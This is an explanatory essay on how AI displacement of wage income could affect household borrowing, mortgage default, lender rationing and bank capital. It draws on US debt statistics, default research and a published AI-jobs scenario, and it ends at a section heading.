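# How household credit would change if AI displaced much of wage income

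## What household lending takes from wages

Household credit is money that people borrow for personal rather than business use, through mortgages, car loans, student loans, credit cards and other personal loans. The lender generally provides money now, and the borrower repays it with interest from future income. For people of working age, that income is mostly wages, so a lender who issues a thirty-year mortgage is largely relying on the borrower to earn wages for thirty years.

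Household lenders rely on borrowers' future wages, which advanced AI could reduce. Wage displacement is a lasting fall in what people can earn because AI does the work, whether they lose their jobs or keep them at lower pay. If it went far enough, many borrowers could not repay their debts, and lenders would have to decide whom to lend to without the evidence they now use. Governments might respond with a guaranteed income, meaning regular cash with no work requirement, which could steady credit markets or make them fragile in new ways. No economy has yet lost most of its wages, so the evidence is indirect and comes from cash-transfer experiments, unemployment insurance, loans made against welfare benefits, and economic models. Most of it is American, though Brazil and South Africa have more experience of lending against benefits.

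### How much households owe

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the US central bank. The balances below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The last line is the remainder, mostly store cards and loans from finance companies.

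| Kind of loan | Owed ($ billion) | Share of total | What the lender can take if payment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 13,374 | 70.0% | The home |
| Home equity lines | 481 | 2.5% | The home, after the main mortgage lender |
| Car loans | 1,734 | 9.1% | The car |
| Student loans | 1,656 | 8.7% | Nothing |
| Credit cards | 1,285 | 6.7% | Nothing |
| Other | 575 | 3.0% | Usually nothing |

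A home equity line lets owners borrow against the part of the home's value that they own outright. Secured loans, which are backed by an asset, make up more than four fifths of the total. The rest are unsecured, so the lender can rely only on the borrower's promise to repay and on the courts to enforce it.

The Federal Reserve Board reports more household debt than the New York Fed does. The Board's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households* puts the total at $20.9 trillion at the end of 2025, about two thirds of it mortgages, and its *Recent Developments* (2026) puts it at $21.4 trillion at the end of June 2026. The Board's total is larger partly because it includes the debts of nonprofit organisations, while the New York Fed uses a sample of credit reports and so misses debts that lenders do not report. Gaps in reporting also distort the credit-report data. About half of the $257 billion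 rise in mortgage balances in the third quarter of 2026 was old loans reappearing after such a gap. Household debt equals 0.90 of a year's disposable income, close to the lowest ratio since the late 1990s, excluding the pandemic years.

Most borrowers are paying on time. Delinquency means being behind on a payment, usually by 30 days or more. Derby (2026) reported in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* that 5% of household debt was delinquent, up from 4.7% three months earlier. That is about the same as before the pandemic and far below the level during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Student loans are a bigger problem, with 10.9% of balances more than 90 days late. Default is a lasting failure to pay that ends in foreclosure, repossession, bankruptcy or a write-off by the lender. It is rarer than delinquency because many people catch up. The New York Fed's *Quarterly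 Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) shows that about 137,000 people had a new bankruptcy on their credit reports in the second quarter of 2026, and about 55,000 had a new foreclosure.

These figures come from an economy where most people who want work have it. The Federal Reserve attributes low mortgage delinquency to large home equity cushions and strong underwriting, which is the lender's assessment, before making a loan, of whether the borrower is likely to repay. Home equity depends on house prices, and underwriting depends heavily on wages.

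### Where the wage enters

Mortgage lenders ask for pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements, and often contact the employer again shortly before the loan closes. Since the financial crisis, federal law has required them to determine in good faith, from verified income or assets, that the borrower can repay. Card issuers must also consider ability to pay, but they can usually rely on the income an applicant states. The federal government lends to undergraduates without testing whether they can repay. Its application form asks about income to judge financial need, while repayment depends on what the student earns later.

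The lender then calculates the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax. In a hypothetical example with two households, Household A is a couple earning $150,000 a year, with a $400,000 mortgage at 6.5% over 30 years. They pay $2,528 a month on the mortgage and $1,300 on property tax, insurance and other debts. Mortgage lenders count all of these payments, so the couple's ratio is $3,828 divided by $12,500, or 30.6%. Household B is one renter earning $36,000 a year, or $3,000 a month, with $450 of monthly debt payments and a ratio of 15%.

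This measure makes B look like the safer borrower, which is somewhat misleading because the $450 leaves out rent, and a person on $3,000 a month may have very little left after paying it. But the ratio does show how much income A could lose and still qualify for a mortgage. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys many American mortgages from lenders, has accepted ratios of up to 50% from otherwise strong applicants. At $3,828 a month, A would reach 50% on an income of about $92,000, so the couple could lose almost two fifths of their pay before failing the test for their current mortgage. If they earn equal amounts and one of them loses a job, the ratio rises to 61%. Lenders don't repeat the test on an existing loan, so the mortgage would continue on its old terms, but the couple would fail the test for a new one, including a refinancing that might have cut their monthly payment.

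The usual American credit scores contain no income figure. They rank people by whether they paid on time, how much of their card limits they use, and how long they have had accounts. The Federal Reserve calls borrowers prime if their score on one common scale is above 719 and subprime if it is below 620, and prime borrowers owe most of the debt. A good score still depends on wages, because wages paid the bills that the score records. But losing a job doesn't change people's scores until they miss a payment or run up their cards. A lender who relied on scores during a fast wave of displacement would be looking at records that people built while they still had jobs.

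Finally, wages give unsecured lenders a way to collect after default. A secured lender can sell the home or the car, while an unsecured lender can sue and, with a court judgment, have the employer send it part of each pay cheque, within legal limits. Few card debts reach this stage, called wage garnishment, but the possibility gives borrowers a reason to settle and gives the debt some resale value to collection firms. Garnishment is of little use against a borrower with no wage.

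### What default risk does to the price of a loan

A short calculation shows how much these things matter. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $1 at interest rate R, so that the borrower owes 1 + R at the end. Let p be the probability of default, and let L be the loss given default, the share of the amount owed that the lender loses when a borrower defaults. With probability 1 − p the lender receives everything, and with probability p only the fraction 1 − L. The average receipt is

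(1 − p)(1 + R) + p(1 − L)(1 + R) = (1 + R)(1 − p·L).

The lender had to get the dollar from somewhere, from depositors or investors, at a funding cost f. It breaks even when the average receipt equals 1 + f, which gives

1 + R = (1 + f) / (1 − p·L).

With a funding cost of 5% and a loss given default of 80%, which is plausible for an unsecured loan, the break-even interest rate is about 6.7% if the risk of default is 2%, and 25% if the risk is 20%. Collateral lowers the break-even rate a great deal. If the lender would lose only 20% of the debt after selling the asset, the rate at a 20% risk of default would be 9.4%.

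Falling wages raise both p and L. More borrowers default, and lenders lose more on each default because there is less pay to garnish and because homes and cars sell for less when many would-be buyers have also lost their wages. If L for that secured loan rose from 20% to 50%, the break-even rate would rise from 9.4% to 16.7% with no change in the number of defaults.

The share of balances that newly become 90 days late, expressed as a yearly rate, is a better guide to a realistic p today than the share that are already seriously late. The latter was 12.8% for credit cards in early 2026, but it includes old debt that lenders have already written off, as Fox Business' *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated* explained. For the last quarter of 2025, the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Grow Modestly; Early Delinquencies Level Out for Non-Housing Debts*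 (2026) put the yearly rate of new 90-day delinquencies at 7.13% for cards, 2.95% for car loans and 3.26% for all household debt. Some of those borrowers recover, so these rates probably overstate default a little. The 20% in the example is nearly three times the current rate for cards and about six times the rate for all household debt.

The break-even rate is best read as a floor, because the formula leaves out running costs and profit, and actual prices also depend on competition. *How Market Position Shapes Credit Card Interest Rates* (Herkenhoff and Morelli, 2026) examines how similar borrowers can get different card rates where lenders hold a large share of the market.

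### Why lenders refuse instead of charging more

Lenders often refuse a borrower with a 20% default risk rather than charge 25% interest to cover it. In the classic explanation, given by Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss in 1981, raising the interest rate changes who borrows and how they behave, and past some point it lowers the lender's return.

Suppose the 20% default risk is an average over two equal groups that the lender cannot tell apart, one with a risk of 2% and the other with a risk of 38%. A rate of 25% covers the losses on the whole pool. But the safer group's own risk would justify a rate of only 6.7%, so many of them will borrow elsewhere or not at all. If they all leave, the lender holds only the 38% group and needs to charge 51% to break even.

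A higher interest rate also raises the risk of default by making payments larger. Suppose charging 25% raises that risk from 20% to 30%. The break-even rate is then 38%. If charging 38% raises the risk to 40%, the lender gets back about 94 cents on the dollar, which is worse than if it had charged less. For some borrowers, there may be no rate at which the loan pays for itself. Refusing to lend can look even more sensible when state laws cap interest rates and the lender may have little idea whether a borrower's default risk is 10% or 30%.

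The mortgage market is consistent with this argument. McBride (2026) points out in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that recent data show almost no new mortgages for people with credit scores below 620 and few for those below 660, while a large majority went to people above 760. This evidence is only suggestive, because counts of new loans do not distinguish applicants whom lenders rejected from people who never applied. Still, if lenders mainly charged extra for risk, there would presumably be more low-score loans at high rates. If AI displaced wages, a good part of the damage could therefore be loans that are never made, which delinquency statistics do not record.

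### Three kinds of wage loss

How far p and L would move depends on how the wages go, and "AI displaces labour" covers situations that have little in common.

The mildest case is a period of unemployment followed by a lower-paid job. Suppose one partner in Household A loses a $75,000 salary, spends six months looking, and then finds work at $55,000. The ratio of payments to income rises from 31% to 61% during the search, then settles at 35%. Nearly all the difficulty comes during the search, and a lender who lets the couple postpone some payments will probably be repaid eventually. Layoffs have always caused this pattern, so there is plenty of data on it.

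If a large minority of workers, perhaps one in five, permanently lost most of their earning power while everyone else carried on, postponing payments would no longer help, since no new wage would be coming to make them up. Lenders would have reason to ask whether an applicant's occupation will last as long as the loan, which they can't learn from pay stubs. People in the surviving occupations might notice little change in their own access to credit, unless their neighbours' forced sales lowered the value of their homes. Towns that lost their main industry offer a partial guide to these effects.

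In the most extreme case, wages shrink to a small part of most households' income, and people live on public transfers and the returns from any assets they own. If Household A's wages fell to a tenth, the couple would earn $15,000 a year and owe about $46,000 a year in payments. Income checks built around employers, credit scores fitted to the behaviour of wage earners, and garnishment would all stop working at the same time. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that heavy borrowing exposes households to distress if their incomes decline or their assets lose value. In this case both could happen together, and to most borrowers. Evidence from ordinary layoffs is very useful for understanding the first of these situations, somewhat useful for understanding a displaced minority, and not very useful for understanding an economy with few wages.

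### Kinds of payment that might replace wages

A lender would treat some kinds of state payment quite differently from others. A guaranteed income is paid regularly and has no work requirement, but a programme may restrict it to poor households or to the residents of one city, and a pilot ends when its funding runs out. A universal basic income is a guaranteed income paid to everybody, so nobody loses it by taking a job.

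Unemployment insurance goes only to people who have lost a job and, usually, are looking for another. It replaces a share of the old wage, called the replacement rate, and in most US states it lasts at most 26 weeks. One-off payments, such as the cheques the US government sent in 2020 and 2021, can clear a debt or cover a few missed instalments, but they add nothing to next year's income, so an underwriter has little reason to count them.

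Whether a household can keep paying its debts depends partly on the form of the replacement income. Suppose everyone in both households loses all wages and each adult receives a flat $1,000 a month. Household B gets a third of its old wage, which covers its monthly debt payments and leaves $550 for rent and everything else. Household A gets $2,000, which is 16% of the couple's old wages and does not cover even the mortgage payment. Now suppose each household instead receives unemployment insurance at half its old wages. B gets $1,500. A gets $6,250, enough to cover the $3,828 in bills with some left over. In practice, states cap the weekly benefit, so a couple on $150,000 would receive a good deal less than half. The benefit would also end after some months, while the mortgage runs for thirty years.

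## Why borrowers default when their income falls

Some households keep paying the mortgage after losing much of their income, and others stop paying even though their income hasn't fallen. Lenders' losses from wage displacement would depend on how common each is.

Economists have three explanations of mortgage default. In a cash-flow default, the borrower cannot pay because a job loss, an illness or a divorce has left too little money. In a strategic default, the borrower could pay but chooses not to because the home is worth less than the debt, which is called negative equity. Under the third explanation, the double trigger, borrowers default only when they have both too little money to pay and negative equity. On this view, a borrower who loses income but has equity will sell the home, and a borrower who has negative equity but a steady income will keep paying.

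| Explanation | Income kept, positive equity | Income lost, positive equity | Income kept, negative equity | Income lost, negative equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Pays | Defaults | Pays | Defaults |
| Strategic | Pays | Pays | Defaults | Defaults |
| Double trigger | Pays | Pays | Pays | Defaults |

All three explanations predict default when a borrower has both lost income and negative equity (the last column), so we can't tell from such a default which explanation is right. The answer matters for policy because replacing lost wages could prevent most of lenders' losses if borrowers default for lack of cash, but would do little for lenders if negative equity alone makes people default.

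### Borrowers with no reason to walk away

Mortgage records rarely include the borrower's current income, so earlier researchers often used the local unemployment rate instead. That rate is a poor guide to whether a particular borrower has lost a job, so using it made income losses look less important than they were. Estimates of the share of defaults in the Great Recession that were strategic, meaning the borrower could pay but chose not to, ran from 30% to 70%.

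Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, linked JPMorgan Chase customers' mortgage records to their bank accounts and studied about 139,000 defaults between 2008 and 2015. They counted three missed payments as a default. This is a looser test than a lasting failure to pay, but their results barely changed when they used the start of foreclosure instead.

The comparison group was borrowers who defaulted with positive equity. They had nothing to gain by walking away from a home worth more than the debt, so something else must have caused them to default. In the year before default, their monthly income fell by an amount equal to 92.8% of the mortgage payment. The fall was 87.1% of the payment for defaulters with negative equity, but only 0.9% for all borrowers with negative equity, most of whom kept paying.

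If every default by people with negative equity were strategic, the defaulters' incomes should have fallen no more than those of other people with negative equity, by 0.9%. If none were strategic, they should have fallen by about 92.8%. The actual figure lies most of the way towards the upper end:

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 93.8%.

So about 94% of these defaults required some adverse event in the borrower's life, and 6% were strategic.

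To divide up the 94%, Ganong and Noel estimated how much negative equity itself raises default. House prices in some cities consistently respond more than in others to regional price changes, and they used this difference to estimate that negative equity raises the default rate by 43%. Without negative equity, there would have been 1/1.43, or 70%, as many defaults. These are the cash-flow defaults, and the rest of the 94%, or 24% of all defaults, are double-trigger defaults. Eliminating negative equity would therefore have prevented 30% of defaults, compared with 94% for eliminating the adverse events.

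More than three fifths of the defaults in the sample were by people with positive equity. In principle, they could have sold the home or borrowed against it, but selling takes time, and lenders are reluctant to extend a home equity loan to somebody who has just lost a job. Defaulters' bank balances averaged less than two weeks of income. The large equity cushions that American homeowners now have would therefore greatly limit lenders' losses on each default, but would do less to prevent missed payments.

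This evidence has two limits. First, "adverse event" covers anything other than negative equity that leads to default, including large bills and even missing payments on purpose to qualify for easier terms, so the 94% includes more than job losses. Second, only 0.5% of defaulters owed more than twice what their home was worth, and among them the strategic share was 11% to 13%. A larger fall in house prices than that of 2007–2009 could make strategic default more common.

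### Most people who lose income keep paying

Nearly all defaulters have suffered some kind of loss, but this doesn't mean that most people who suffer a loss default. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) used a long-running survey to study 7,404 American households with mortgages in 2009, 2011 and 2013. The researchers classed a household as unable to pay if its income after housing costs was below a subsistence budget that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses for its own mortgages. Of the 531 households in this group, 89% were up to date or at most one payment behind. Even among those with little or no equity, the figure was about 80%.

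The pattern is similar for unemployment itself. Unemployed households made up 5% of the sample and 20% of the defaulters, which implies that only around 11% to 13% of unemployed households were in default.

Gerardi and colleagues suggest that people who can't afford their mortgage pay it by drawing on savings, borrowing elsewhere and getting help from relatives, though they could not trace the money in a survey conducted every two years. This matters for displacement because savings and credit run out. A survey taken on a single date will include many households that are partway through their savings and haven't missed a payment yet. The 89% is reassuring about ordinary unemployment, but it could be a poor guide to what the same households would do in their third year without a proper wage.

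The two teams disagree about strategic default. Gerardi and colleagues found that 38% of defaulters could have paid without cutting their consumption, and took this as a sign of strategic motives. Ganong and Noel applied a similar test to the same survey. By that measure, 39% of defaulters with negative equity could have paid, but so could 37% of those with positive equity, who had no strategic motive. The test was apparently picking up errors in reported income and spending. This reply seems persuasive, but the survey included fewer than 250 defaulters, which limits how much it can settle.

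Gerardi and colleagues find that losing income has a large effect on default. They estimate that when unemployment cuts a household's income after housing costs by 10%, its probability of default rises by about 1.5 percentage points. When a mortgage rises from 75% to 125% of the home's value, the predicted probability of default rises from 10% to 17% for a low-income household and from 3% to 5% for a high-income household.

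Borrowers may be tempted to have a court cancel unsecured debt, such as credit card balances, just as they may be tempted to walk away from a mortgaged home. In *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity in Household Bankruptcy* (2023), Sasha Indarte compared how bankruptcy filings respond to more generous debt relief and to extra cash from lower mortgage payments. She found that filings were about five times as responsive to cash. For unsecured debt, as for mortgages, a shortage of money seems to matter much more than the gains from not paying.

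### When the wage does not come back

Most of this evidence comes from people who had some prospect of finding similar work. Household A, the couple with a $400,000 mortgage and $3,828 of monthly housing costs and debt payments, can illustrate what happens without that prospect. Suppose they spend another $3,172 a month on everything else, for a total of $7,000, and have $42,000 in savings. If both lose their jobs and are out of work for six months, then ignoring unemployment benefits, they miss no payments but use up their savings.

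If they then return to full pay, they take home roughly $9,800 a month. With $2,800 of that to spare, they can rebuild their savings in 15 months, and their lender may never learn that their income fell.

Suppose the best jobs they can find pay 40% of their old wages. They take home about $4,300 a month. Even if they cut their other spending to $2,000, they are $1,528 short every month. With $15,000 of unused card limits at 21% interest, they can cover the shortfall for about nine months. They then default on the mortgage anyway, and probably on the cards too.

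A payment pause has the same weakness. If the lender suspends the $2,528 mortgage payment for six months, the couple owe an extra $15,168 afterwards. They could clear this in about six months if they were back on full pay. If they were still on 40% pay, they would save perhaps $1,000 a month during the pause and then face the same shortfall with a larger debt.

The two cases look identical for the first six months, but the right decision at the start differs. The couple should use their savings to keep the home if they will return to full pay, but should probably sell straight away, while they still have $42,000, if their wages are gone for good. Neither they nor the lender knows which will happen, and each month spent waiting to find out uses up savings that would help the couple if their wages never return.

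### Selling, easier terms and write-downs

Household A can sell the home to clear the debt if the price covers the mortgage and selling costs. At a price of $500,000 and selling costs of 6%, they would receive $470,000, repay the mortgage and keep about $70,000. At $380,000, they would be almost $43,000 short. Their original savings would have nearly covered the gap, but they have spent them during six months without work, so they could sell only if the lender accepted less than it is owed. They would also need somewhere to live, so selling helps only if renting costs much less than owning.

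Alternatively, the lender can modify the loan by lowering the interest rate or extending the term. On 40% of their former pay, the couple can afford about $1,000 a month towards the mortgage. Extending the loan from 30 years to 40 at the same 6.5% rate only reduces the payment from $2,528 to $2,342. Cutting the rate to 3% as well brings it to $1,432, which is still more than the couple can afford, though it would be enough for a household that had lost a quarter of its wages.

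To lower the payment to $1,000 a month, even at 3% over 40 years, the lender would also have to write the debt down from $400,000 to about $279,000. At the original interest rate, those payments are worth about $171,000 today, so a lender that expects to recover $300,000 by foreclosing and selling the home will foreclose. If so many homes are for sale that it expects only $150,000, it does better by writing down the debt. Write-downs therefore make most sense for lenders after house prices have collapsed, when they have the most losses to absorb.

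Some borrowers cannot afford any payment, so a lender has no reason to modify their loans instead of foreclosing. Gerardi and colleagues calculated that 15% to 40% of delinquent borrowers, depending on the definition of affordable, would have needed their payments cut to zero.

These results also explain why lenders seldom offer help before a borrower falls behind. Suppose a lender reduced payments for 100 households with inadequate incomes and little equity. About 80 would have paid anyway, and the reduction would prevent roughly ten defaults. If displacement were permanent, far fewer than 80 could keep paying without help, so early help would be better value. But lenders would have to recognise the loss as permanent before seeing many defaults, and their records from earlier recessions would give them reason to wait.

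### Skipped payments as insurance

A borrower who stops paying doesn't lose the home immediately. Each month of delay before foreclosure is worth $2,528 to household A, in effect a loan the lender never agreed to make. *Essays on Private Consumption Smoothing Mechanisms* (Herkenhoff, 2014) includes a chapter, written with Lee Ohanian, that treats skipped payments as "informal" unemployment insurance. In its model, delinquency can last a long time and is often reversible, so it affects how hard people look for work and which wages they accept. The foreclosure delays of the 2007 recession and its aftermath raised the unemployment rate in the model by a third to three quarters of a percentage point.

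This kind of insurance is most useful to someone who will find a good job if given time to look. Someone whose occupation has disappeared gets a period of cheap housing followed by foreclosure. That could still be valuable, since the household can use the money it saves to move or retrain. But the lender pays for this insurance, and would have to raise interest rates on new loans if it expected many borrowers to use it this way.

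Skipping payments also damages the borrower's credit record. *Life after (Soft) Default* (De Giorgi and Naguib, 2023) followed about two million Americans in credit files from 2004 to 2020. A delinquency of 90 days or more lowered people's credit scores by about 100 points at first, and up to ten years later their scores were still 16 points lower. Their incomes were about $7,000 a year lower, or 14% of the average. The paper compares defaulters with similar people who had not defaulted, but it describes this analysis as fundamentally descriptive. The missed payments may not have caused the whole $7,000 difference, because a lasting loss of earnings that led to the delinquency would produce the same pattern.

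### What happened when imports displaced workers

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, imports displaced many American factory workers, and many of the jobs did not return. This lets researchers test how households borrow when work disappears for good. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) compared local areas by how exposed their industries were to foreign competition. It used shipping costs to measure exposure, on the reasoning that goods that are cheap to ship face more competition from abroad.

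They found that households in the exposed areas borrowed more. Between 1999 and 2007, debt grew 2 to 4 percentage points more in an area with exposure one standard deviation higher, or roughly $470 to $950 on average debts of $23,500. Average income there was about $2,100 lower in total over the same years, so borrowing made up for only part of the loss. Most of the extra debt came from homeowners borrowing more against their homes, mainly where house prices were rising fast. In areas with slower price growth, exposure had no clear effect on this kind of borrowing.

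In economic theory, people should borrow to get through a temporary loss of income and cut their spending after a permanent one. Many households in areas exposed to import competition seem to have mistaken a permanent loss for a temporary one. Using a survey of older Americans, Barrot and colleagues found that people in these areas systematically underestimated how long unemployment caused by imports would last. Families may instead have borrowed because they were unwilling to cut their spending or wanted to retrain. The borrowing stopped when house prices fell, and households in these areas that had taken on more debt became more likely to fall behind on their mortgages and lose their homes.

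This is the same sequence as household A's second case, with home equity in place of a credit card. Early statistics can be misleading because, for several years, lenders in the exposed areas would have seen growing balances secured on homes that were rising in value, which looks like healthy demand for credit. If AI displaced wages gradually, the first sign in the credit data might be more borrowing, with defaults following years later.

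### How displacement by AI could differ

The scale could be very different if AI displaced much of wage income. The $2,100 accumulated over eight years and is an average over everyone in an area, most of whom kept their jobs. Household A would lose $90,000 a year on 40% pay.

House prices might also respond differently to AI than they did to import competition. Exposure to imports had no measurable relation to local house price growth between 1999 and 2007, so displaced workers could borrow against homes that were still gaining value. Those workers were a small part of a national economy in which most people's wages were secure and there were plenty of buyers and willing lenders. If AI reduced wages in many occupations and regions at the same time, house prices would probably fall too. More defaults would then be double-trigger defaults, and many households would lose the option of selling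 when they needed it.

Lenders may have learned to expect displacement as well. Before 2007 they lent readily to people in declining industries. A lender who believed that AI was about to replace an applicant's occupation might refuse a home equity loan or reduce a card limit while the applicant was still employed. Households would then build up less debt than they did after the import shock, but they would also have less to live on while they looked for work, so any defaults would come sooner.

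Finally, people might become more willing to default strategically. Ganong and Noel found that a standard economic model predicts many more defaults by people with deep negative equity than actually occur. To make the model fit, they had to assume that borrowers consider default as bad as a permanent 25% cut in consumption. Part of that aversion may come from attachment to the home, which displacement wouldn't change. But part may come from the loss of access to future credit. A borrower with no prospect of a wage that a lender would accept has already lost most of that access, so has less reason to keep paying for a home worth less than the mortgage.

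## Which borrowers would lose income first

Lenders' losses from wage displacement would depend on whose income fell and how much those people owed. Past American recessions tended to hit construction workers, factory workers and young people hardest. AI is best at computer work, much of which is done by well-paid people with large mortgages and high credit scores. If they lost income first, defaults would come from borrowers whom lenders consider very unlikely to default. So far, though, the rise in missed payments has come mainly from poorer and younger borrowers, and it has likely causes other than AI.

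### Exposure and displacement

Economists usually measure an occupation's exposure to AI by listing its tasks and judging how many AI could perform. The Czech National Bank's *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* defines exposure this way, and warns that it does not mean jobs will disappear and does not show whether AI will replace employees or help them.

Suppose AI halves the hours that a team of ten accountants spends on each client. The firm then needs only five accountants if it keeps the same number of clients, but all ten if lower fees bring in twice as many. The accountants' exposure to AI is the same in both cases, so exposure alone doesn't determine how many lose their jobs.

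Lower-paid workers are also exposed. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* cites a 2023 study of 436 occupations by Gmyrek and colleagues, which found that 24% of clerical tasks were highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. A January 2026 analysis by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre found that clerical workers are highly exposed and have little capacity to recover from losing a job, according to Mortgage Professional America's *AI is coming for loan officers. Some will adapt. Many will not*. A displaced clerk would probably miss a payment sooner than a displaced engineer, who has more savings. But the engineer usually owes much more, so lenders could lose more on engineers even if fewer of them defaulted.

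### Why the safest borrowers may be exposed

Lenders estimate default risk from the records of past borrowers. Those with high incomes and stable jobs rarely defaulted, so lenders' models rate similar applicants as safe. Hurlin and Pérignon (2026), in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, point out that people with these characteristics also tend to be more exposed to AI. The borrowers who look safest on past evidence may therefore be the most likely to lose wages to AI.

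Mortgage lenders favor these people. In France, binding rules introduced in 2021 limit debt payments to 35% of income and loans to 25 years, though banks may make exceptions for a fifth of their new lending, according to an Assemblée nationale report. American lenders have no such national limit, but they now make most new mortgages to people with credit scores above 760, as McBride showed.

Hurlin and Pérignon built a stress test that estimates, borrower by borrower, how AI adoption would affect a bank's loans. In the test, exposure to AI weakens a borrower's ability to repay, through job loss or lower pay, and this raises the capital that the bank must hold against the loan. They applied the test to a set of artificial borrowers calibrated to the French mortgage market. As AI adoption increased, capital requirements rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest,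 though the safest loans would not necessarily end up needing the most capital.

### Why banks hold so little capital against safe loans

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Many large European banks may use their own estimates of default risk to work out how much they need. For residential mortgages, the international formula is

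K = L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − p].

Here K is the capital required for each dollar lent, p is the probability of default within a year, L is the loss given default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term beginning with Φ estimates the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts p because interest income and provisions should cover the average loss. The 0.15 measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together.

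The following figures are for a hypothetical $400,000 mortgage with a loss given default of 20%.

| Yearly risk of default | Required capital |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,520 |
| 0.5% | $4,990 |
| 5.0% | $21,080 |
| 5.4% | $21,930 |

A bank with a thousand of the safest loans would need $1.52 million of capital against $400 million of lending. Each default would cost it $80,000, so this capital would cover 19 defaults beyond the expected number. Banks normally hold more than the minimum, but the margin is still small if the bank has misjudged the risk.

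The table also helps explain the sixfold result. If AI added 0.4 percentage points to the default risk of both a safe and a risky borrower, required capital would rise by about $3,470 for the safe loan and $850 for the risky one. The shape of the capital formula alone could therefore produce a gap of roughly four to one.

The formula's use of the same correlation, 0.15, for every mortgage may be a bigger problem, because AI could displace many people in the same few occupations at once. If the correct correlation for the safest loans were 0.30, each would need about $3,710 of capital instead of $1,520, with no change in average risk.

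For mortgages, most American banks use fixed regulatory weights that don't vary with the borrower's credit score, so their required capital would respond less. The 2020 capital rules for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do take credit scores into account.

### The limits of a synthetic portfolio

Results from artificial borrowers can't show that AI exposure has made anyone default. Calibration can make a portfolio resemble the real market in incomes and loan sizes, for example, but the result also depends on how much pay the researchers assume exposed workers will lose, and on how exposure, income and savings are correlated across households. If the most exposed borrowers also have a year's wages in the bank, many of them could sell their homes or find other work before missing a payment. French mortgages have produced so few losses that there is little data to check these assumptions against,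 so the sixfold figure should not be read as a forecast.

Hurlin and Pérignon's practical advice needs weaker assumptions. As HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests* reports, they argue that banks should include occupational exposure in their tests. A test that copies the job losses of past recessions will show few losses among well-paid office workers, whatever the true size of the risk to them.

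Banks seem to treat exposure to AI as good news when they lend to companies. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied banks' own default estimates for private firms in four large euro-area economies. As attention to AI grew after the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered their estimates of default risk for firms in highly exposed industries by about 5%. This is compatible with a higher risk for households. A firm that replaces staff with AI saves the wages that were paying the staff's mortgages, so a bank that lends to both could gain on the firm and lose on its former employees.

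### A scenario for prime mortgages

The best-known version of the worry about safe borrowers comes from an investment research firm. CitriniResearch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published a memo in February 2026 as though it were writing in June 2028, with unemployment at 10.2% and the American stock market down 38%. The firm calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", and it invented the figures for later years. Its argument about mortgages has four premises:

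1. Mortgage lenders assume that borrowers will go on earning roughly what they earn now, for thirty years in most cases.
2. AI cuts white-collar pay for good.
3. High earners use savings to keep up appearances for two or three quarters, so the damage reaches the official data late.
4. The people who would normally buy their homes have lost income too, so house prices fall.

In the scenario, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. If her mortgage took 30% of her old salary, the payment would be $4,500 a month, more than her new pre-tax income of $3,750. Her lender made no mistake by the usual standards, since she had a good income and a clean record when she borrowed. By contrast, many of the loans that failed in 2008 were bad from the start.

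In CitriniResearch's scenario, mortgage delinquencies have started rising in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin but remain well below their 2008 levels. A full mortgage crisis has not yet occurred, but CitriniResearch says one could follow.

#### Thirty years of similar income

A lender doesn't need thirty years of steady wages, because most owners sell or refinance long before then. Refinancing would be hard for someone without a steady wage, but selling the home could still repay the lender.

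Suppose household A bought its home for $500,000. With selling costs of 6%, the price could fall by almost 15% and a sale would still cover the $400,000 mortgage. In the scenario, prices fall over a year by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. At those prices a displaced owner could still sell and repay in full, so lenders would lose little even if many owners missed payments. House prices would therefore have to fall a good deal further than they do in the scenario to cause the mortgage crisis it describes.

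#### Permanent cuts in white-collar pay

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, mainly disputed how fast displacement would happen. Its reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), noted that unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the reply also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than companies now use. If the extra demand made computing more expensive than labour for some tasks, companies would keep people on to do them.

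These are good reasons to doubt that the change would take only two years, but weaker reasons to think it won't happen during a thirty-year mortgage. The cost of computing protects a job only while it exceeds the cost of the worker, and it has generally fallen over time. The job postings also date from early 2026, while most of the damage in the scenario comes in 2027 and 2028.

Citadel Securities also argued that companies and their owners would invest or spend the profits from AI, or pay them in tax, so total demand need not collapse. This seems right, and it is a strong objection to the scenario's wider story of a shrinking economy. But it is less reassuring for mortgage lenders, because shareholders' spending helps a displaced engineer keep up payments only if it leads to a new job at similar pay.

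A milder possibility is that wages stagnate instead of falling. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Borrowers with fixed-rate mortgages could usually cope because their main payment wouldn't rise. They would miss the pay rises that normally make a mortgage easier to carry over time, but that is far less dangerous to a lender than a borrower losing three quarters of their salary.

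#### Savings that hide the damage

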